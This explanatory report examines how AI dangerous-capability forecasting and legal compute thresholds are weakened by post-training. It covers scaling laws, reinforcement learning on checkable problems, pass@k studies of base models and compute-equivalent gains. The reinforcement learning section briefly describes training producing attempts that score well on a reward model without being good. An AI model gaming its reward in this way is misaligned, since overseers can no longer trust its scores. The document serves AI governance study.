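# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities when post-training outweighs scale

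## How training compute came to stand for danger

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating in advance whether an AI system will have abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. For years, forecasters relied mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model, because larger training runs produced more capable models fairly consistently. They therefore extrapolated the size of training runs to predict future capabilities, and lawmakers set compute thresholds in law to identify which models to watch.

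Researchers call this number training compute. For notable models, it grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house research service. It is now a less dependable guide to a model's abilities, because training after the main run and computation used while a finished model works can raise ability by more than the old relationship would suggest. The effect on forecasts and laws depends on what the number includes and why people trusted it.

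### From pre-training to use

A large language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, developers run the model over trillions of tokens, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. This stage uses compute to make the predictions and calculate the adjustments. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained in how to behave towards a user. Some developers then add "mid-training" on selected material. For its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) used this stage to emphasise science, mathematics and code as a foundation for later reinforcement learning.

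Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the learning on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a human rater, a second model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the attempts and to learn from them.

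Post-training used to take a small share of training compute. For Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took 3.5 × 10²³ operations, about 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used for pre-training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. By early 2025, post-training's share had reached roughly 20% for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

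The training total excludes inference compute, the computation a trained model uses on a task. A single request uses a tiny amount compared with a training run. Summed over hundreds of millions of users, however, inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article. A user can also concentrate inference compute on one hard problem by letting the model reason at length or try many times.

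### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares a model's total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, would be the speedometer reading.

Nobody needs to watch the chips to estimate the total. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked it out from the structure of the network. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Tracing the error back through the network, to find out how each parameter contributed to it, costs about twice as much again. That is six operations per parameter per token:

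training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under the 10²⁵ at which the AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk. Many models send each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters active for that token count, so a trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion per token gets the same figure. This arithmetic matches an example in the European Commission's guidance, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

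The formula applies to text the model learns from. Generating a token without learning from it takes only the first two operations per parameter. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generation, so its compute has to be counted separately.

A second method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed they reach, usually between 20% and 60%. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that, 10,000 of them would complete the example above in 26 days. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

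### What a scaling law predicts

During pre-training, developers track the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Scaling laws describe the loss on text the model has not seen.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that test loss fell along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute spent in the best way, the curve was

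loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the compute and C₀ a constant that depends on details such as how one cuts text into tokens. The exponent is small, and the returns are correspondingly poor. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. Ten times the compute lowers it by 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much, if the curve held that far. But the returns were steady, and that made them useful: a developer could fit the curve to cheap runs and read off roughly what an expensive one would achieve.

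The curve is an empirical fit, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls a scaling law "a local empirical model", and details of this one have already changed. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go into larger models. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found, from more than 400 training runs, that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The paper tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and beat Gopher across a wide range of tests despite the equal compute.

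Loss also doesn't directly measure the capabilities a government would worry about. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on a benchmark of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way benchmarks are scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about a third, so a gradual improvement in skill can produce a sudden jump in the score. This may well explain the arithmetic result, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because an intrusion into a computer network also tends to need every step to work.

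Erben and colleagues conclude from the evidence that pre-training compute closely tracks loss, while total compute only weakly tracks average scores across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any individual task. A dangerous capability looks much more like an individual task than an average.

### The chain from compute to danger

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of the idea, Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the reasoning behind it: compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of these correlations is perfect. The errors also accumulate across the three steps. If each correlation were 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between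 compute and risk would be about 0.5.

The link from compute to loss assumes that developers use similar methods and data, and divide their compute sensibly between parameters and tokens. But methods improve over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve as much after three years as 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP did at the start, and increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed compute threshold.

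Predicting a model's abilities from its pre-training loss requires assuming that what happens after pre-training adds little, or adds about the same to every model, so that ranking models by loss also ranks them by what they can do. Few people had reason to examine this assumption closely while post-training was 1% of the budget, but it is now the one most in doubt.

The last step, from ability to danger, leaves out conditions in the rest of the world, which can change while the model stays the same. Heim and Koessler's examples include how many malicious actors there are and what they can do, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society copes with attacks and emergencies.

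### The original case for and against

Regulators adopted training compute as a measure for practical reasons. A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large run, so it knows approximately how much compute it will use before there is a model to test. After training, a cloud provider's usage records can confirm the figure without revealing the code or the data. Operations can be counted on any chip, so companies' totals are comparable. In a 2025 article about how compute was becoming a less reliable proxy, Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind still credited it with these advantages.

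Compute thresholds were also attractive because they could be set at a level too expensive for universities and small firms to reach. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million, at a price they called rather optimistic, and that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost ten times as much. They proposed using compute only as a first filter, much as EU law singles out online platforms with 45 million monthly users for closer attention. A model above the threshold would be subject to notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed.

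They also advised counting only pre-training compute. The scaling laws described pre-training, fine-tuning usually used about 1% of the total compute, and other developers fine-tune a released model repeatedly, so recounting each version would be a heavy burden. They knew that enhancements after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and they relied on the later testing to catch these gains. They warned that the proxy would weaken if pre-training became less decisive, but expected any such shift to be gradual.

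The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the main case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she judged them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She observed that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that the scaling laws behind the thresholds had held up only for pre-training loss. Some abilities, such as code generation, followed predictable curves, but others scaled erratically, and lawmakers needed forecasts several orders of magnitude out, where extrapolation is weakest. As a test case, she used the lower threshold of 10²³ that the United States had set for models trained on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it by a factor of six without any clear sign of greater risk.

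Hooker's best-known evidence is that small models had begun to beat large ones. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters, and the best small models on a public leaderboard went from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. This is weaker evidence against counting FLOP than it seems, because training compute also depends on the amount of data, and a small model trained on far more text can use a good deal of compute. Her harder point to answer is that access to tools, a search engine, a longer input or written-out reasoning can each make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its training FLOP. A FLOP count can also overstate danger, since two models with equal totals get the same rating even if only one has had safety training.

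The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest, since both rejected using compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of a threshold. That is a good reply about false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing. But it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which never undergo those tests. A threshold works as a filter only if the dangerous models are also the ones that took the most compute to train. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, when nearly all of the compute went into pre-training.

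Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, which found that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. Erben and colleagues recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, including during post-training. They admitted that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen such a large shift towards post-training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) thought thresholds were still worth keeping because the most capable models will probably continue to have a great deal of compute behind them.

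If post-training outweighs scale, training compute still gives some indication of which models to examine, but much less of what those models can do. Forecasters then have to ask whether they can still predict dangerous capabilities, and from what evidence. Lawmakers have to decide what should trigger oversight when training compute may no longer show how capable a model is.

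## What post-training adds to the same base model

The clearest way to measure what post-training adds is to compare models that share a base model. Any difference between them has to come from later training or from how long each model works on a question, because their pre-training was the same. The best-known gains of this kind came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

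### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it, training starts from a base model, or from a model that has already had some fine-tuning. It needs a large set of problems that come with known answers or automatic tests, usually competition mathematics and programming exercises. The developer then runs a loop:

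1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning before a final answer. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the attempts differ.
2. A program, the verifier, gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the model's usual score on that problem. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-usual attempts become more probable and the tokens in worse-than-usual attempts less probable.
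4. The adjusted model attempts the next problems, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Its average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The algorithm makes every token in the correct attempts more likely, including useless detours, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, including sound steps. A single problem therefore does little to separate the steps that helped from those that didn't. Over thousands of attempts, useless detours appear in both right and wrong answers, so their effects roughly cancel out, while helpful steps appear more often in the right ones.

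If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so it will rarely learn from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning builds on successes that the model already produces occasionally.

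In symbols, training tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a problem from the training set, y for an attempt at it and r for the reward. Since r is either 0 or 1, J is simply the share of single attempts that succeed. A model gets no extra credit under this formula for being able to solve a wider range of problems if someone gave it many tries.

The main algorithms differ in how they estimate the model's usual score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and uses the average score of a group of attempts, as in the example above. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs, on tasks that included single mathematics questions and long jobs at a computer terminal where the reward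 arrives only at the end. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches of attempts to catch up with PPO. This is roughly what one would expect, because it takes more attempts to find out which actions helped when a single reward covers hundreds of them.

The reward doesn't explicitly depend on length, yet models trained this way write much longer reasoning. This is probably because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a twenty-token answer leaves little room to work out a hard problem. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation and lets it use its earlier results. Attempts in which it checks a result or tries a second approach are longer, and on hard problems they are also right more often, so training makes them more common. Base models can already reason this way. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers that base models gave to the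 hardest problems in one mathematics contest and found that they tended to be long and to include reflection on earlier steps.

Some of the extra length in the model's reasoning may come from how GRPO calculates its updates. The original form of GRPO averages each attempt's adjustment over its tokens, so a long wrong attempt gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one, which can make wrong answers longer. Longer reasoning is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model reasons better.

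The method works best where a program can check answers, because it can mark millions of attempts cheaply and by the same standard. Elsewhere, developers train a reward model to imitate human or expert ratings. This can work well. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. But a reward model only approximates those ratings, and a long training run tends to produce attempts that score well without being good.

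Reinforcement learning will probably improve models' hacking skills sooner than their hands-on biology skills. It suits cyberattack because a program can check whether an intruder has obtained a hidden file. It is much less suited to laboratory biology, because nobody can check in seconds whether a written protocol would work at the bench, although exam-style biology questions with known answers can be checked quickly.

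### GPT-4o to o1, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero

Epoch AI compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with o1-high, OpenAI's first reasoning model at its highest effort setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the score rose from 48% to 77%. Blind guessing scores 25%, so after the standard correction for guessing, the share of questions answered without guessing rose from about 31% to 69%. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a benchmark of competition problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%.

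Epoch AI's best guess was that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. This is consistent with the 2020 scaling law, under which 10% more compute lowers the loss by only about half a percent.

The comparison has serious confounds. It isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute o1's training took. o1-high also generates far more reasoning per question, so the gain combines the effect of training with the effect of extra inference compute. These effects are hard to separate because the training made the extra tokens useful; GPT-4o would probably gain much less from the same number of tokens. The combined gain is the relevant measure of what a user can do with the finished model, but it overestimates how much the training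 alone contributed.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case, because the company applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model without fine-tuning it first. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a gain of about 18 problems. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding that much compute to pre-training instead would have lowered the loss by a little under 1%, according to the 2020 curve.

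The main doubt is about the starting score. Yue and colleagues observed that base models often reply in the wrong format or with nonsense unless the prompt contains worked examples, so part of the 61-point rise may come from learning to state an answer in a form the checker accepts. The rest of the rise is still large, but the training consisted largely of the kind of problem in the test, and the result doesn't show how much the model improved at anything else.

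Gains like these don't require a reasoning model. The open model OLMoE's average score on its team's own set of tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although the team left most of the pre-training unchanged. A researcher who worked on the model reports this in the Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*.

### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

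Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess which of the leading companies' models shared a base. Then two companies published figures they had kept secret. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI companies to agree on common limits that depend partly on loss. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued against relying on loss alone to set such limits because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was first author on the 2020 paper on scaling laws and still calls loss "an excellent research tool".

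To show this, Kaplan compared the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of his figures. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports most of the same figures, some of them rounded.

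| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's text comes from its own codebase. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the figures as averages per token in natural logarithms. If that is right, a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, compared with about 42% for GPT-4.5.

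GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The close match also makes it more plausible that o1 was built from GPT-4o, because two separate pre-training runs would be unlikely to produce such similar losses, though this can't prove it. o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, and their losses differ by only 0.002. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of unseen text is small, so that difference is probably too small to mean anything.

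GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, and its lower loss came with a 10-point gain on the index. A forecaster who ranked the models by loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, which scores 12 points higher.

The Claude figures follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. When Claude 3.7 came out in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview quoted by Interconnects that most of the improvement in versions 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. The three equal losses support his claim. Most of the 10.5-point rise came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

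Newer models show the mismatch too. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, but scored 177.4. Claude Fable 5.2, with a loss of 0.237, scored 179.4. These gaps are small, and the August model may have had less post-training when Anthropic tested it. Over a wider range, loss and score improved together. Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, while Anthropic's best internal model in November had 0.225 and 186.3. We can still infer a good deal about ability from loss. Faisal reports Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper ...".

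A lower bound is useful to forecasters, but they usually need an upper bound to assess danger. Several features of the data also make it hard to say how much of each gain came from training. o1 and o3 reason at length while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer more or less directly, so comparing them again mixes the effects of training and inference compute. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which makes comparisons between the companies unreliable. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee an identical base model, because two models could predict OpenAI's code equally well on average while one knew more chemistry. Kaplan was also defending a position, though the reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3 depends on losses that OpenAI itself published.

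Mowshowitz drew a broader conclusion from OpenAI's curve. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so he attributed OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This is probably right in direction but too strong. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, the same text contains fewer of them and each is harder to predict, so a better base model could show the same loss per token. The comparisons among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 are safer evidence because they all fall after that change.

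### Whether the ability was already there

Researchers disagree about how post-training produces these gains. One view is that the base model already has the relevant abilities in an unreliable form, and post-training brings them out. Interconnects calls this the elicitation interpretation and compares it to Formula 1, where teams often keep the same chassis and engine for a season but make the car much faster by improving everything else. Pachocki similarly writes that later techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka says that pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training helps the model access it. The other view is that post-training teaches new skills.

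The argument for elicitation rests partly on how little data reinforcement learning needs. OpenMathInstruct-2, a project that taught models mathematics from worked solutions, used up to 14.3 million examples. Interconnects reports that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can do much better. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, so the model seems more likely to be learning which of its existing methods to use than learning much new mathematics. The objection is that the model attempts each problem many times during a run, so it receives far more verdicts than there are problems.

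In Interconnects' account of elicitation, post-training changes more than style. An earlier proposal, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", held that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that a small set of examples is then enough to teach it a suitable format. The article rejects that conclusion because a model that learns to reason at length scores higher on a range of hard tests. It also accepts that developers can teach new skills in post-training. But it is hard to know whether a skill is new, because the model was trained on trillions of tokens that may well have included examples of it.

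A sharper test uses pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, is 72%. A large k therefore reveals abilities too unreliable to show up in an ordinary test. If reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve however often it tries. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model should catch up as k grows.

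Yue and colleagues ran this comparison in 2025. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. Each model got the same prompts and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. Two other trained models, chosen because they were especially strong on AIME, began with a lead of nearly 30% and also lost it. The researchers found the same crossover in programming and in problems that involve images.

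Training can reduce the number of problems a model can solve, as an invented example shows. A base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 90%, but the methods that help with A are wrong for B, and B falls to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt, which the algorithm maximises, rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model will only ever solve A. Yue and colleagues observed the same trade-off, with pass@1 rising and pass@256 falling during training.

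Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that models solved least often. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model had one for 23 out of 25. On AIME, the base model had solved seven such problems. One was too unclear to judge, and five of the other six had valid reasoning. The samples are small, especially for AIME, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

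The researchers also checked how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base models, and found that the base models could already have produced it. They concluded that current reinforcement learning draws on what the base model can do and doesn't go beyond it. The one clear exception they found among post-training methods was distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

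The result holds for the models that Yue and colleagues tested, which were small by the standards of leading companies. One of the programming models had trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps, about a tenth as many steps as R1-Zero. Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might overcome the limit.

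*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Practice on easier related problems might help by raising its success rate on the hard problem from practically zero to a level that the algorithm can reinforce. Repeating this could take a model far from its starting point, even if each step stayed within what it could already do occasionally.

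The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. A base model that gets each of twenty independent steps right 30% of the time will complete the whole task about once in 29 billion attempts. If post-training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. In one sense training added nothing, because the base model could already do each step some of the time, but nobody could have used it for the task or would ever have seen it succeed. Network intrusions also require many steps, whereas the questions that Yue and colleagues used call for one answer or one program.

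### Sampling a base model to forecast the jump

If the elicitation view is mostly right, a developer could forecast much of the gain from reinforcement learning before running it. The developer would choose tasks that represent a dangerous capability, have the base model attempt each one a thousand times, and count the tasks it solved at least once. Reinforcement learning could then make the model reliable at those tasks.

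The test takes little compute compared with training. A thousand attempts at each of 100 tasks, at 16,384 tokens per attempt, come to about 1.6 billion tokens. Generating them with the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.004% of the compute used to train it.

The base model's pass@256 would serve better as an upper bound on the trained model's single-attempt success than as a prediction of it. Yue and colleagues measured the gap between the two, and it stayed large for all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. A developer that used pass@256 as its estimate would have overestimated the performance of every one of them, although a better algorithm could close some of the gap.

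The answers also have to be hard to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, sixteen blind guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time, so a forecaster learns nothing from pass@k on the many biology and chemistry tests that use this format. On long tasks, even a thousand attempts may not produce one success. A developer could instead start the model at each stage in turn, estimate its success rate there, and calculate how often it would complete the whole task if training raised all of those rates. This requires already knowing the stages, which isn't always the case for a new kind of attack.

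A result of zero would be only partly reassuring, because a model that fails a task a thousand times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a training run that made 64 attempts each time it reached the task would produce at least one success about one time in six, and could begin to reinforce it. Base models also perform badly when the prompt doesn't suit them, so some of the failures may reflect the format more than the model's ability.

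If post-training creates abilities, as distillation does and as training with a curriculum may do, then counting the base model's successes gives only a minimum for what the finished model can do. A forecaster would have to rely mainly on how much post-training added to earlier models, and assume that the next round will add a similar amount. The 2025 experiments support the view that post-training elicits existing abilities, at least for short problems and modest training runs. They don't settle the question for the long tasks and much larger runs of 2026, which a forecast of dangerous capabilities has to cover. Leading companies could investigate it by comparing their base models with the finished versions at large k. Outsiders can do so only where a developer has also released the base model.

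## Expressing a post-training gain as extra training compute

A 29-point rise on a science test is hard to compare with a 61-point rise on a mathematics contest, and neither has an obvious relation to a legal threshold in FLOP. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve a test score as much as a given technique does. They applied it to post-training enhancements, a term for any techniques that improve a model after pre-training. The term is broader than post-training because it includes prompts and software that don't change the model's parameters.

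### The four steps

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The definition assumes that developers divide compute optimally between parameters and training tokens, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts that reach each score. It also assumes that the extra compute in C′ goes into ordinary pre-training rather than training aimed at the test.

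The third step, finding C′, is the hard one because developers rarely train a series of ever larger models for that purpose. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they searched published results for cases in which a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. In Google's PaLM family, for example, a prompting technique improved the 62-billion-parameter model's score on school-level word problems by more than an increase to 540 billion parameters did. Both models had trained on 780 billion tokens, so the larger one had taken about nine times as much compute. Since it still scored lower than the small model with the technique, the gain was more than 9. With no larger PaLM to test, C′ could not be estimated more exactly. Most of the survey's figures are lower bounds for this reason.

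Where no such pair existed, the researchers sometimes fitted a curve. If a score rises by s points with each tenfold increase in compute, an enhancement that adds g points has a gain of

10^(g / s)

In one mathematics experiment, using 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points, or about 8.7 points per tenfold increase. A better way of training the model that graded the answers added 8 points, which at that rate is equivalent to using about 8 times as much training compute. Estimates like this can err in either direction.

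### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with the extra compute it required.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
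| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, software that has a model test and revise its work along many branches | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts | More than 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
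| Better data | Fine-tuning on puzzles the model wrote and a computer checked | More than 22 on a programming benchmark | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

On the tests where they helped, most of the techniques matched the gain from increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some matched a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures are for models from 2020 to 2023. Reasoning models now write out their steps without special prompting, so multiplying a 2026 model's compute by the old gain from prompting would count much of the same improvement twice.

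The PaLM comparison used chain of thought, a technique in which the prompt contains a few problems with step-by-step solutions and the model then writes out its own steps. It needs no training, but the answers can be ten times longer. The gain of more than 9 is probably too high, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it easy to outperform. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models of 52 and 175 billion parameters and got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Most of those tests also involved less mathematics, so part of the drop is due to the choice of questions.

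The verifier gave a larger gain but required much more computation per answer. OpenAI researchers had a model attempt 7,500 training problems many times, then fine-tuned a copy to predict which attempts were correct. On new problems, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the copy chose among them. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model with only ordinary fine-tuning. Someone with one valuable problem to solve might pay for 200 times as much computation per answer, but a company with millions of users probably wouldn't.

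InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, then trained it with reinforcement learning to produce answers that human raters preferred. Both steps together used about 0.3% of GPT-3's training compute. The gain was more than 130 on three other language benchmarks and zero on many others. The 3,900 figure comes from a test of how often raters preferred the model's answers, which is what the training had optimised. The survey calculated it by multiplying a gain of 30 from fine-tuning by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning. Nobody observed the full gain directly, as the largest GPT-3 in the comparison had only about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest.

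### A model below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then finds an enhancement with a gain of 10 on a test of cyberattack skills. On that test, the model performs like an unenhanced one trained with

10 × 5 × 10²⁵ = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

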